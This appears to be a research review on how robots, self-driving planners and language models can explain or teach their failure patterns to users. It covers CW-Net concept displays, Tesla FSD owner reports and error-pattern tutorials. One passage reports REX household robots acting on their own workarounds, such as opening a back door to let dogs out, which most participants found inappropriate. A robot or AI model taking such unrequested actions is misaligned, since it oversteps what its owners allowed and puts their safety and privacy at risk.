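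The researchers filmed both versions and a third in which the robot said only that it could not complete its task. They showed the videos to 186 people online. Each person saw all three versions, with a different failure in each, and chose the cause from a list after each video. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly.

| Cause of the failure | No reason given | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
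| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Participants also rated the proactive robot as more intelligent and trustworthy, and 127 of them preferred its explanations, while 49 preferred the reactive ones. The two versions differed in content as well as timing, so these results do not establish that earlier explanations are better. The reactive robot could report only that it had been unable to pick up a screw because it could not detect one, while the proactive robot could report that the bin was empty. The action-only and context explanations in the work of Das and colleagues differed in much the same way, and this difference could account for the whole result. Isolating the effect of timing would have required giving people the same sentence before the failure in one video and after it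 in another.

The timing ratings are suspect because participants rated the reactive robot's timing as more appropriate than that of the robot that gave no reason, even though both spoke at the same point. Participants seem to have judged the content when asked about timing.

In the proactive version, the robot also anticipated the failure instead of the person. Its warning is useful to a worker standing next to it, who can refill the bin, but less useful to the owner of the table-clearing robot, who may be upstairs when the warning comes. The warning also depends on someone having thought of the right condition to check. The researchers inserted their checks by hand, and a robot with no check for clear glass would go ahead without warning. An owner who relied on its warnings might then assume that the glass was safe.

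Peña-Cáceres, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems*, distinguish "feedback", which explains what a smart home has done, from "feedforward", which tells the user what to do next. In one example, the home has found a broken sprinkler and asks its owner to adjust it. This message guides the owner's next action, but it comes after the sprinkler has failed. The 118 people who evaluated the system's explanations rated their experience of them. They liked the messages, but the results don't show whether they could foresee the next fault.

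A robot can also describe its abilities before anything goes wrong. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) compared a robot that volunteered this information with one that gave it only in response to the user and one that never gave it. People enjoyed talking to the robot that volunteered the information more than to the one that never gave it. The study found no significant difference between the robot that volunteered it and the one that gave it only in response, but speech recognition problems with the latter make that comparison hard to interpret. A tutorial before first use would go further and teach people what the system gets wrong.

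An explanation given after a failure may help prevent the next one. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots*, note that failures can recur because people don't know what a robot can do, so they included repeated failures in a study where people and a robot filled a shelf together. People also start to predict failures without any explanation. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) recorded reactions to a coffee-making robot's mistakes outside the laboratory. Participants speculated about what the robot would get wrong next, and one was waiting for it to drop something. The study did not measure whether such guesses were right. A person who has seen one capsule fall may expect the robot to drop everything, and an explanation could narrow that expectation to the situations where a drop is likely.

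After a failure, people tend to want help putting things right. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of reactions to the failures of a robot that fetches items from a hospital crash cart, people wanted the robot to acknowledge the failure aloud and tell them what to do about it. Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, likewise found that 24 participants preferred speech to lights, pictures and other cues, but they based this preference on how human the explanation seemed. A user might like a robot's spoken apology and still not anticipate when it will fail again.

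### Testing, revising and the risks nobody asks about

*REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) shows how testing can change a design. It studies household robots that meet an obstacle, work around it on their own and explain what they did. For example, a robot told to put groceries on the kitchen counter puts them on the table instead, because another family member has told it to keep the counter clear.

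In the first round, 162 people read about such incidents online. When the robot did nothing and gave no explanation, 13.5% of responses called its explanation helpful. The share rose to 58% when the robot found an alternative and named the type of problem, to 83.3% when it also gave details of the problem, and to 93.2% when it justified its alternative as well. The largest gain in trust and satisfaction may be due as much to the robot taking action as to the explanation.

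In about a quarter of the responses to the two fuller explanations, participants mentioned learning what the robot could do and how to phrase future requests. One participant felt able to tell which tasks suited the robot. Another concluded that the robot understood the kitchen's rules and layout well enough to follow a vaguer instruction next time. That is a lot to infer from one success, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether either participant was right.

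The first round also exposed problems with the robot's solutions. When it could not walk the dogs, it opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants who read about this thought it was inappropriate. Others disliked a robot that had tracked their routines, or one that made extra work by taking flowers from one vase to fill another. The second round, in which 24 people interacted with a physical robot, focused on these risks to safety, privacy and convenience. Five of the eight who considered safety risks thought the robot should not attempt its own solution at all, so better wording of the original explanation would not have satisfied them.

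A serious objection to designing explanations this way is that people cannot ask about a risk they have never heard of. A new owner of the table-clearing robot, for example, has no reason to ask whether it can detect glass. Schmude and colleagues found "blind spots", where participants felt they were missing something but could not say what. Only two questions in that study concerned misuse. Participants asked about errors and limitations without help, but they asked how reliable the predictions were only after seeing the sample questions.

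Sample questions are therefore one answer to the objection, although everyone in the study received them in the second period, so people might have thought of some of the new questions over time anyway. Realistic incidents are another, since people may not think about an open back door until a robot opens one. Both methods help people notice what they don't know, but someone still has to give them the information. The trials revealed the table-clearing robot's problem with clear glasses, so its designers should tell owners about it even if no owner has ever asked.

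Designers should then test the message by asking owners to make predictions. Suppose the first version reads, "Please move wine glasses yourself. The robot often cannot see them." Owners call it clear and helpful. But when the designers show them photographs of laid tables and ask what the robot will miss, they name the wine glasses but not the jam jars and clear plastic boxes, which it also misses. The designers change "wine glasses" to "anything you can see through" and test again with new photographs, including items the robot handles well, to check that owners have not become wary of everything. If they had asked only whether people liked the message, they would have kept the first version. The second version still covers only what the engineers thought to try. If they never tested the robot with a wet plate, neither they nor the owner will know to expect trouble with one.

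## The case for live explanations in familiar concepts

A message written in advance can cover only faults that someone has already found. Supporters of live explanations would rather show people what a system is responding to while it runs, in terms they can compare with what they see around them. If a driver sees a cyclist ahead but the car's display shows none, she has reason to suspect a fault, even one that no engineer has listed.

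The strongest evidence for this approach comes from CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), which researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tested in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described a first version of the work, and *Nature* published a revised version in September 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly used surveys, simulators or a human driver imitating an automated car. Some had asked a language model to explain the car's behaviour afterwards.

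### How the planner chooses a path

In Motional's car, a perception module turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, including the road and the objects on it. A planner uses this description to decide where the car should go next, and a controller then steers and brakes accordingly. CW-Net explains only the planner's choices.

One part of the planner, *G*, takes the scene *s* and produces *k* candidate trajectories, τ<sub>1</sub> to τ<sub>*k*</sub>. Another part, *H*, condenses the scene into a list of numbers, *h*. An encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate into a further list, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *E*(*h*, τ<sub>*i*</sub>), representing that trajectory in that scene. A final layer, *R*, turns each *z*<sub>*i*</sub> into a single score, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>), and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score.

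The score estimates how closely a trajectory resembles human driving. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people treat as good driving from how they drive, to train the planner on 80 hours of expert driving. Stopping behind a stationary vehicle scores well because the human drivers did it, not because anyone gave the planner a rule about it.

Suppose the car comes up behind a parked van, and the planner scores carrying on at 0.2, slowing down at 0.5 and stopping at 0.9, so the car stops. An engineer can see that stopping scored highest but not why, because the numbers in *z*<sub>*i*</sub> have no names.

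### What CW-Net adds, and what "faithful" means here

Kenny and colleagues removed the scoring layer *R* and put two new layers in its place. The first, *C*, is a concept classifier. It turns *z*<sub>*i*</sub> into a set of scores, *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, for named types of scene such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". The second, *R′*, works out the trajectory's overall score from those concept scores alone:

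*r′*<sub>*i*</sub> = *R′*(*C*(*E*(*h*, τ<sub>*i*</sub>)))

The car again follows the highest-scoring trajectory, and the dashboard shows that trajectory's concept scores as percentages. In the van example, the driver might see "Approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" as the car slows.

The researchers trained only the planner's new layers. They trained *C* to match the labels on the training scenes, and *R′* to prefer the trajectories that the original planner would have chosen. According to MIT News, the training data contained 130 million labelled examples. In simulation, the car's driving performance changed by less than 1% on every measure. A manufacturer could therefore add such a layer to an existing planner without retraining the whole network or accepting worse driving.

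Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the system bases both its explanations and its decisions on the same concept scores, which are the only information that *R′* receives. A heat map made with LIME, by contrast, is an estimate from outside the system and has no effect on its decision. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) draws the same contrast with explanations in ordinary language, which can be easy to understand but inaccurate.

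This guarantee applies to the scores, but not necessarily to their names. The researchers trained the new layers both to reproduce the planner's decisions and to match the labels, so the score called "Close to cyclist" may also carry other information that helps with driving. The labels describe types of scene, whereas the planner chooses between trajectories within one scene. Some labels can help with that choice, since one trajectory may approach a stopped vehicle while another turns away from it. But the scores must also capture finer differences between trajectories, and a driver who reads only the label cannot tell what those are.

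The dashboard also leaves out the rejected trajectories. Suppose *R′* adds up weighted concept scores, and "Approaching stopped vehicle" is 80% for all three trajectories. The concept then adds the same amount to each and has no effect on which one is chosen, even though it is the most prominent number on the display. To understand the choice, the driver would have to see how the chosen trajectory's scores differed from the others'.

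### Three mistaken beliefs on the test track

The researchers tested CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher who directed the tests. The dashboard showed a map of the objects the perception module had detected, the planned trajectory and the concept percentages. The planner was an earlier experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", so the researchers had some odd behaviour to explain.

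In one test, the car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up and dropping off pedestrians. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display gave a high reading for "Close to another vehicle", which pointed to parked cars nearby. To check, the driver moved the car farther from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The reading fell and the car drove on, contrary to what the driver's original belief implied. The driver now had a way to get the car moving again. However, the researchers used a variant of CW-Net for this test that ran alongside the planner, and they acknowledge that its explanations may be less faithful.

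At another spot, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place. After they aligned the two runs in time, the concept readings differed by a distance of only 1.12 and the speeds by 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. The cone was therefore not the cause, and Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with stopped vehicles. They do not report that the driver drove differently afterwards, though Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and eventually fix the fault.

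In the third case, the safety driver expected the car to stop for a cyclist. The driver could choose the speed at which to switch on self-driving, which determined how fast the car approached. At first the driver started far back and switched it on while the car was already moving. The car stopped safely every time, but the reading for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and became more cautious, and in a second round of tests started the car from a standstill, closer to the cyclist.

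This caution was justified, since only the emergency braking had prevented a collision. Later analysis showed that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner produced dangerous paths because it had no suitable input for cyclists.

The cyclist case is the best evidence for live explanation, because the driver learnt about a fault from a series of successes. The driver could see the cyclist and knew what CW-Net's display should have registered, so its reading was informative, unlike the heat map of the lane-keeping system's success. The dashboard map alone would probably have misled the driver. The perception module had detected the cyclist, so the map presumably showed the cyclist, and a driver could easily have concluded that the car was planning around them.

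The case also shows how narrow a faithful explanation can be. The reading was accurate about the planner, but it was the backup safety system that stopped the car, and that system was not among the concepts. The driver learnt that something was wrong with how the planner treated cyclists, but had to wait for the engineers to find out what had been braking the car.

### From a corrected belief to a forecast

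In all three cases the driver began with a wrong explanation of something the car had already done. Correcting it helps the driver anticipate failures only if the new belief leads to better predictions. The table compares what each belief would lead a driver to expect in some new situations.

| New situation | Expectation from the first belief | Expectation from the corrected belief |
|---|---|---|
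| Parked cars on a street with no pick-up zone | The car drives past | The car may stop |
| The same stretch of track without the cone | The car drives on | The car brakes |
| A cone on a different road | The car brakes | No clear prediction |
| A cyclist ahead | The planner chooses to stop | The planner may choose a path that hits the cyclist |

The correction about parked cars is the most useful for predicting what the car will do. It describes a failure pattern the driver can recognise elsewhere, and the driver tested it by moving the car and watching what happened.

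The correction about the cone removes a false pattern but does not show the driver where else the car will brake. The driver could already predict braking at this spot from the earlier stops alone. To predict it elsewhere, the driver needs to know which other places the planner treats like a road with a stopped vehicle on it, and CW-Net cannot provide this. Kenny and colleagues note that it can identify a resemblance to a type of training scene but cannot explain in what way the scenes are alike. An earlier method by some of the same researchers compared scenes with particular examples, and they suggest that combining the two might help.

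In the cyclist case, the driver's first belief had predicted every stop, but the corrected belief is better because it also predicts what would happen if the backup system engaged late or not at all. Nobody tested that prediction on the track, for safety reasons. The explanation revealed the most dangerous of the three faults, but a study that scored only the driver's predictions of whether the car would stop would have found no benefit from it.

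The setting also made it easier to learn from the display than it would be on an ordinary road. With a researcher in the car to direct the tests, the team could repeat an approach several times, move the car and take away the cone. This let them test the ideas they got from the display. A commuter might see an odd percentage once, in traffic, with no way to check it. The track tests also had no comparison driver without the concept readings, so they cannot show how much of the extra caution came from the display.

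"Approaching stopped vehicle" also peaked only shortly before the car braked, which may be too late for someone to take in the reading and act on it during the same approach. The driver in the cyclist tests needed several runs to notice the low reading, and then started later runs by choosing a slower speed before switching on self-driving. The live display thus helped mainly by teaching the driver something to use next time.

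### What the online studies measured

For the 2024 version, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 people. One group received CW-Net's explanations and the other received generic ones, so that both had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief. The average rating across the three situations was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations.

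That is a large effect, and it suggests that people other than safety drivers can understand such explanations. But participants rated an account of a past event, which measures foresight indirectly at best. People who have just read that a car stopped because of nearby vehicles will be less inclined to blame a pick-up zone. The study had no group that received a plausible but false explanation. If false explanations had changed people's minds just as much, the result would show that people believe what a display shows, whether or not it is correct.

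The two online studies in the revised paper directly measured how well people predicted the car's behaviour. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and the other analysed data from 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The larger study compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. The researchers reported that people in both studies made better predictions with explanations, and that in the larger study this held for surprising events too. MIT News describes the improvement as significant, but neither account gives its size.

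This is much better evidence than the agreement ratings. Speed and steering are a demanding baseline because they already help people predict what a car will do next. A driver who sees that the car is slowing hardly needs a concept to predict that it will stop. If people did better with concepts than with speed and steering figures, the concepts probably gave them information they could not get from the car's motion.

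This evidence does not yet show that people can foresee failures. The larger study examined situational awareness, which researchers usually divide into noticing what is present, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Someone can correctly predict that a car will brake without realising that it has no reason to. To test whether people can foresee failures, an experimenter would have to include cases where the planner was about to make a mistake and similar cases where it was not, and ask people to tell them apart. Surprising events come closer to this test than routine ones, but a surprising action can be correct, as when a car brakes sharply for a child the observer has not seen.

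The recordings in the larger study also came from public roads while a person drove the car. They gave participants more realistic and varied scenes than the test track could, but participants did not see the planner get into trouble while controlling a car. As The Rundown points out, the results do not establish that CW-Net reduces crashes.

### How correct an explanation has to be

CW-Net's readings of the scene were often wrong. In the 2024 version, the concept classifier had an average precision of 23% (the share of its positive readings that were right) and an average recall of 77% (the share of real instances it picked up). If the concept "Approaching stopped vehicle" matched these averages, the classifier would flag 77 of every 100 scenes that contained a stopped vehicle, along with about 258 scenes that did not. The Rundown reports that the revised paper's supplementary results also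 show classification errors.

The driver needs to know what the planner is responding to, so a reading that is wrong about the road can still give her the right warning. When the reading for "stopped vehicle" rose beside the cone with no vehicle in sight, it correctly showed what the planner was responding to, and the car was about to brake for nothing. Such false readings would make the display useless for many other purposes. A passenger who wanted to know whether there was a stopped vehicle ahead would do better to look out of the window.

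Driving suits this kind of comparison unusually well because most adults can tell at a glance whether a cyclist is in front of them, without knowing anything about neural networks. A patient shown the concepts behind a reading of her own X-ray would have no comparable way to notice that one of them was wrong.

But mismatches can be common and harmless. Suppose a car meets 1,000 cyclists, and its planner is about to choose a dangerous path for 20 of them. The display gives a low cyclist reading in all 20 cases. In the other 980, the planner chooses a safe path, but the classifier misses the cyclist 23% of the time, which produces about 225 more low readings. The driver therefore sees about 245 low readings, of which 20 precede a real danger. A low reading means the risk is about 8% rather than 2%, which is useful to know, but more than nine in ten of these warnings would be false alarms. A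 driver who took each one seriously might reasonably stop looking at the display.

Repeated readings are stronger evidence. On the track, the cyclist reading stayed below 1% throughout every initial test, which suggested a consistent problem rather than an occasional error. The cause was still unclear. Kenny and colleagues attribute the unsafe trajectories to missing inputs, but elsewhere they suggest that the low reading could reflect too few training scenes with cyclists or an ineffective training method. The driver could sensibly slow down without knowing which explanation was right, as long as the reading reflected a real weakness in the planner.

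A high reading is harder to use. Suppose the car approaching a red light had a concept called "Approaching red light" that read 95%. The driver would probably relax, but the reading would show only that the planner had classified the scene under that concept. The planner could still give its highest score to a trajectory that crossed the junction. A concept display could therefore help a driver notice that the car had failed to detect a signal, but it could also falsely reassure her that the car would respond to one. She would also have to check the planned trajectory to see whether the car was going to stop.

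How correct the explanation has to be depends on how the user acts on it. If she treats a mismatch as a reason to be careful, errors make her somewhat more cautious than necessary. But a single error could cause a crash if she treats a match as a reason to stop watching. The evidence from the track supports only using a mismatch as a reason for caution.

### How much detail to show

CW-Net's concepts are short, which makes them quick to read but sometimes hard to check. On an empty road, a driver can easily see that "Approaching stopped vehicle" is wrong. On a busy street with a lorry parked on one side, the driver cannot tell whether the concept refers to the lorry or to a vehicle that does not exist. An arrow on the map would resolve this, but CW-Net classifies types of scene, so its concept scores alone do not identify which object produced a reading.

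More concepts would let the display cover more faults. A planner with no concept for glare cannot give the driver a reading for it, even if glare badly affects its choices. MIT News reports that the researchers could extend CW-Net to cover more concepts, but each one would give drivers another number to watch. According to The Rundown, the researchers acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that displays in production cars would have to avoid distracting people. The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited range of situations with one type of planner.

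Software could reduce the burden by making some of the comparisons. In the cyclist tests, the perception module had detected a cyclist while the planner's cyclist reading was close to zero. A program could show the driver only such conflicts, perhaps as "Cyclist ahead, but the planner may not be responding". She would not have to read a row of percentages, but the false alarms in the example above would remain unless the classifier improved. The program would also miss any object that the perception module had failed to detect, leaving the driver's own view of the road as the only check.

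If such a conflict occurred every time the car approached a cyclist, there would be little reason to make each new driver discover it from the dashboard. Motional's driver needed a series of test runs to learn that the planner did not account for cyclists, which someone could have explained in one sentence before the car moved.

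## The case for teaching users where a system fails before they use it

Supporters of advance teaching think users need to know the conditions in which a system fails more than they need the reasons for each of its decisions. A driver who learns those conditions before a trip can take another route or drive the difficult stretch herself, without having to read a display in traffic.

This approach requires failures to fall into patterns, and somebody has to find and describe those patterns. Users then have to recognise them in new cases, and the system must not have changed in the meantime.

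### What people assume when nobody has taught them

Users who haven't been taught where a system fails still have expectations about it, and they often assume that whatever is hard for a person must be hard for a machine. This assumption is a poor guide to generative AI, although it predicts people's failures well, since a child who cannot add will not manage long division. Language models that can write in dozens of languages have failed to count the letters in common words, a mismatch that researchers call the "jagged frontier".

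*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people thought a model less accurate if it made its mistakes on easy tasks rather than hard ones. It also cites evidence that people who have watched an AI system do one task often cannot predict from that how well it will do another.

Their own experiment tested how such errors affect people's willingness to use a tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or a similar complication. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A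 higher bid meant the participant was more willing to rely on the tool.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to work as often for her as in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants therefore lowered their bids as failures increased, but by 6 cents rather than the 20 this simple calculation suggests. They may have doubted the prompts they had to write themselves.

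Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely or never read about AI bid significantly less after seeing five failures on simple diagrams than after seeing five on complex ones. These participants are probably the most like the non-expert users a tutorial would be for.

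The result is mildly encouraging for advance teaching. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors as long as it is clear to them. Calculators, for example, are very unlike people, but everyone relies on them because their abilities are well known. The experiment did not test this directly, because no participant received a description of the error pattern. The researchers propose that as a next step. The comparison of average bids also does not show whether participants had learnt the pattern. Someone who had learnt that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid little for those and more for complex ones, and an average would hide the difference.

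### How cognitive tutorials teach failures

A cognitive tutorial is a short course on how a system generally behaves, including where it goes wrong. Its design draws on what psychologists know about attention and memory. In *Explicit Rule Learning*, Linja (2023) developed one kind for her doctorate and first tried it with a program that reads handwritten digits.

To find the rules, Linja compared the program's successes and mistakes and looked for visible differences. She noticed, for instance, that the program often read a 4 with a closed top as a 9. She then checked each pattern by collecting 100 digits that had the feature and 100 that did not, and counting how the program had read them. It had read 78 of 100 zeros with an open circle as a 6, and had read 60 of 100 zeros with a closed circle correctly, so the rule about open circles was useful but far from certain. She kept the two most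 frequent patterns for each of four confusions, such as 0 with 6, which gave her eight rules.

Each rule had a one-page card that stated it in an "if... then" sentence, showed digits that followed it and digits that did not, and gave the probability that it would hold. Learners then practised on new digits. After each answer, they found out whether they were right, which rule applied and why. In the test that followed, they predicted, without feedback, how the program would read further digits.

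Linja ran four experiments with between 45 and 58 students each. In the first, students saw examples of digits the program had read correctly or incorrectly, but no rules. They predicted its readings correctly 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the other three experiments.

| Training | Second experiment | Third experiment | Fourth experiment |
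|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples only | 69% | 81% | not tested |
| Rule cards only | not tested | not tested | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule cards and practice | 73% | 92% | 91% |

The third experiment makes the fairest comparison between rules and examples, because Linja's rule cards showed the same digits that the examples-only students saw. Students who had the cards and practice did 11 percentage points better. Stating the rules was only part of the reason, since the examples-only students had no practice. The row for practice alone also includes learning from rules, because the feedback explained the rule each time. The experiments do show that people struggle to work out a failure pattern from examples by themselves, and that a few minutes of instruction can largely make up for this.

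The highest scores came in the third and later experiments, after Linja had removed ambiguous digits so that each one fitted exactly one rule. This made the test easier for everybody, and even students with no training scored higher. She had also chosen the digits so that the program misread half of them, although it normally read 89.2% correctly. Someone who used the program every day could predict "correct" every time and be right about as often as the best-trained students were on her test, without foreseeing a single failure. A user at work would also meet digits that fit no rule, or that fit two rules with opposite predictions.

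### What Tesla owners tell one another

Linja could inspect as many of the digit program's mistakes as she liked, but few outsiders can do that with a car. She points out that a manufacturer also has little interest in advertising its product's limits. Owners of Teslas with FSD have therefore turned to one another. They post online about what the car did, guess at the cause, and suggest workarounds. Linja calls this collaborative explainable AI because users, rather than an algorithm, produce the explanations.

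She used posts from the first weeks after Tesla gave many more drivers access to FSD in October 2021. Researchers had divided the posts into 273 statements, each about one event, and two people had independently sorted the statements into 16 categories. The table shows the nine largest categories and how many statements both people put in each.

| Failure reported by owners | Example | Statements |
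|---|---|---|
| Unexpected use of lanes | Hugs the centre of the road, or goes straight on from a turning lane | 71 |
| Unexpected stopping or slowing | Brakes for nothing, or stops half a block before the stop sign | 43 |
| Jerky ride | Brakes or accelerates suddenly | 22 |
| Timid approach | Hesitates to take its turn at a four-way stop | 20 |
| Getting in the way of other vehicles | Follows too closely or almost hits another vehicle | 17 |
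| Approaching an obstacle too fast | Enters a turn or roundabout at excessive speed | 12 |
| Poor turning | Turns too wide or too tightly | 12 |
| Wrong steady speed | Drives too fast or too slowly for the conditions | 12 |
| Wrong use of indicators | Signals late, wrongly or not at all | 11 |

The smaller categories included false collision warnings, out-of-date maps and trouble with U-turns.

Owners have seen these failures on real roads and describe them in words other drivers understand. A new owner who reads that the car hugs the centre of the road knows what to look for. But the counts cover only complaints, so they don't measure how often the car handled the same situation well. The 71 statements about lanes could come from a common fault or from a rare one that annoyed many people. The list also includes only failures that these drivers encountered and reported. None of its 16 categories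 describes running a red light, a failure that NHTSA began investigating four years later.

Linja turned two of the themes, unexpected use of lanes and timid approach, into four rules. One was that the car will most likely drive in the middle of a residential street without painted lines. She suggested that the car might treat the two kerbs as the edges of its lane, but she could not check this without access to the software. She also could not calculate probabilities, so the cards showed a green, yellow or red traffic light for how likely and how dangerous each behaviour was.

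She then tested the rules on 47 students who could drive but had never used an automated car. Half learnt the two rules about lanes and half learnt the two about timid approach. All then watched twelve clips, three for each rule, mostly taken from drivers' own videos. Each clip froze partway through, and students wrote down what they thought the car would do next. They scored 30% higher on rules they had learnt than on rules they had not.

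This is good evidence that advance teaching can help ordinary drivers predict what a real car will do. The design is sound because every student was tested on both taught and untaught rules, so neither general alertness nor familiarity with the test can explain the difference. But the students mostly learnt to predict odd behaviour rather than danger. A driver who knows that the car will wait too long at a four-way stop will be less surprised when it does, though she was unlikely to crash there anyway. Linja had also chosen the clips to illustrate the rules. The students took the test straight after the training, so the results don't show whether drivers remember such limits months later.

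The students' average trust in the car fell from 3.07 before the training to 2.87 after it and 2.70 after the test. Linja regards this as a drawback that later experience of the car's successes might remedy. If the students had trusted the car too much to begin with, the drop could equally be a correction. Of 13 students she interviewed, five said they were now less likely to buy such a car, four more likely and four as likely as before. Nearly all the interviewees said they would look first to Tesla for training, whereas a related study found that experienced owners mostly asked other drivers. New owners may therefore not think to look where the failures are listed.

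### A pipeline for language models

Linja read through mistakes and posts by hand, which would be hopeless for a language model that people use for everything from tax questions to wedding speeches. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, study a way of automating the search. They divide the process into four stages:

1. Researchers give the model a large set of questions with known answers and separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.
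2. A program looks for failure patterns and describes them in plain language, for example "linear equations in one variable".
3. Researchers turn each description into advice, such as not to use the model for linear equations in one variable, and teach it to users with practice questions.
4. They test whether the teaching worked.

Not every pattern is worth a user's attention. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing among them:

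coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

Coverage is the share of the model's mistakes that a user could avoid by learning the pattern. The error ratio indicates how well the pattern separates mistakes from correct answers. Suppose a model makes 200 errors on a set of school mathematics problems. The table compares three invented patterns.

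| Pattern | Errors | Correct answers | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying mixed fractions | 40 | 20 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Any problem told as a story | 150 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Dates in leap years | 3 | 1 | 0.015 | 3.0 |

Users should learn the pattern about fractions. Its error ratio of 2.0 means two errors for every correct answer, so the model is wrong on two-thirds of these problems. A user who solves them herself avoids 40 errors and gives up 20 correct answers. The pattern about stories covers most of the errors, but a user who followed it would reject ten correct answers for every error she avoided. The pattern about leap years is reliable, but it applies so rarely that she would probably forget it before she needed it.

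Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. They note that the right threshold depends on the stakes, and that a doctor might want to know about a pattern with one wrong answer in four.

They then looked for such patterns in sets of questions that people had already sorted by topic, and found some that could be taught, at least for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. In one of these sets, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects called MMLU, every mathematics subject they examined passed the threshold for GPT-3.5. Two of the health subjects also passed, and these accounted for 36.7% of the model's errors on health.

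Getting a program to find the patterns was harder. The researchers tried four methods and had another language model rate how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The most successful method was to show GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, all the errors and ask what they had in common. Its average rating was close to or above 4 for some models. Another method, which earlier researchers had used to teach people, grouped similar questions and then described each group. It never averaged more than 3.25. Its description of a group of abstract algebra questions referred to complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, and a user would have trouble deciding which questions that covers. The ratings did not penalise a method for also describing false patterns.

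### Two tests of the pipeline

Mozannar and colleagues were the first to carry out all four stages, in 2023. According to Stringham and colleagues, this teaching improved people's accuracy when an image-recognition program helped them classify pictures, but not when GPT-3.5 helped them answer MMLU questions. Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, which is how often the person and the system together reached the right answer. This measure can miss what people have learnt, because a person can correctly distrust the model and still get the question wrong.

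Stringham and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different measure. They showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use the model for each one, would not use it or were uncertain. The participants then learnt descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which Mozannar and colleagues had generated automatically, and judged the same 20 questions again in a new order.

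After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants were better at judging when to use the model. The effect was large and statistically significant (*d* = 0.88, *p* = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it, which suggests that non-experts have more to gain. But the lowest score after teaching was 25%.

Accuracy rose for ten of the fifteen groups of questions, stayed the same for one and fell for four. Some of the falls were sharp, which the average does not show. The table shows some of the largest changes.

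| Questions | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Questions that fit no taught pattern | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The descriptions mentioned nearly all the subjects where people improved and none of those where they got worse. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied the descriptions to questions the descriptions did not cover. For example, participants had learnt that the model was good at sociology and may have assumed that moral scenarios were similar. They predicted that it would fail on 16 of the moral scenario questions before the teaching and on only three afterwards. Participants probably made the opposite error with statistics and machine learning. They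 had learnt that the model was bad at quantitative questions, so they rejected its help where they should have accepted it.

The most serious problem in the study is that people can learn a rule perfectly and still apply it to the wrong cases. In the moral scenarios, this led them to rely on the model where it was likely to fail. The problem could not appear with Linja's digits because each digit fitted exactly one rule. Better descriptions might help, and so might practice with questions that seem to fit a pattern but do not.

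Most or all of the average gain may have come from five questions in each set that fitted none of the patterns. Stringham and colleagues added these to find out whether people would apply the rules too widely, and the right response was apparently "uncertain". Nobody got them right before the teaching, but participants could hardly have known then that "uncertain" was the answer the researchers wanted. If these questions made up five of each person's 20, the rise from 0 to 63% would by itself add about 16 percentage points to the overall score. People did learn about global facts and elementary mathematics, but they got worse in other subjects, which may have cancelled out much of that benefit.

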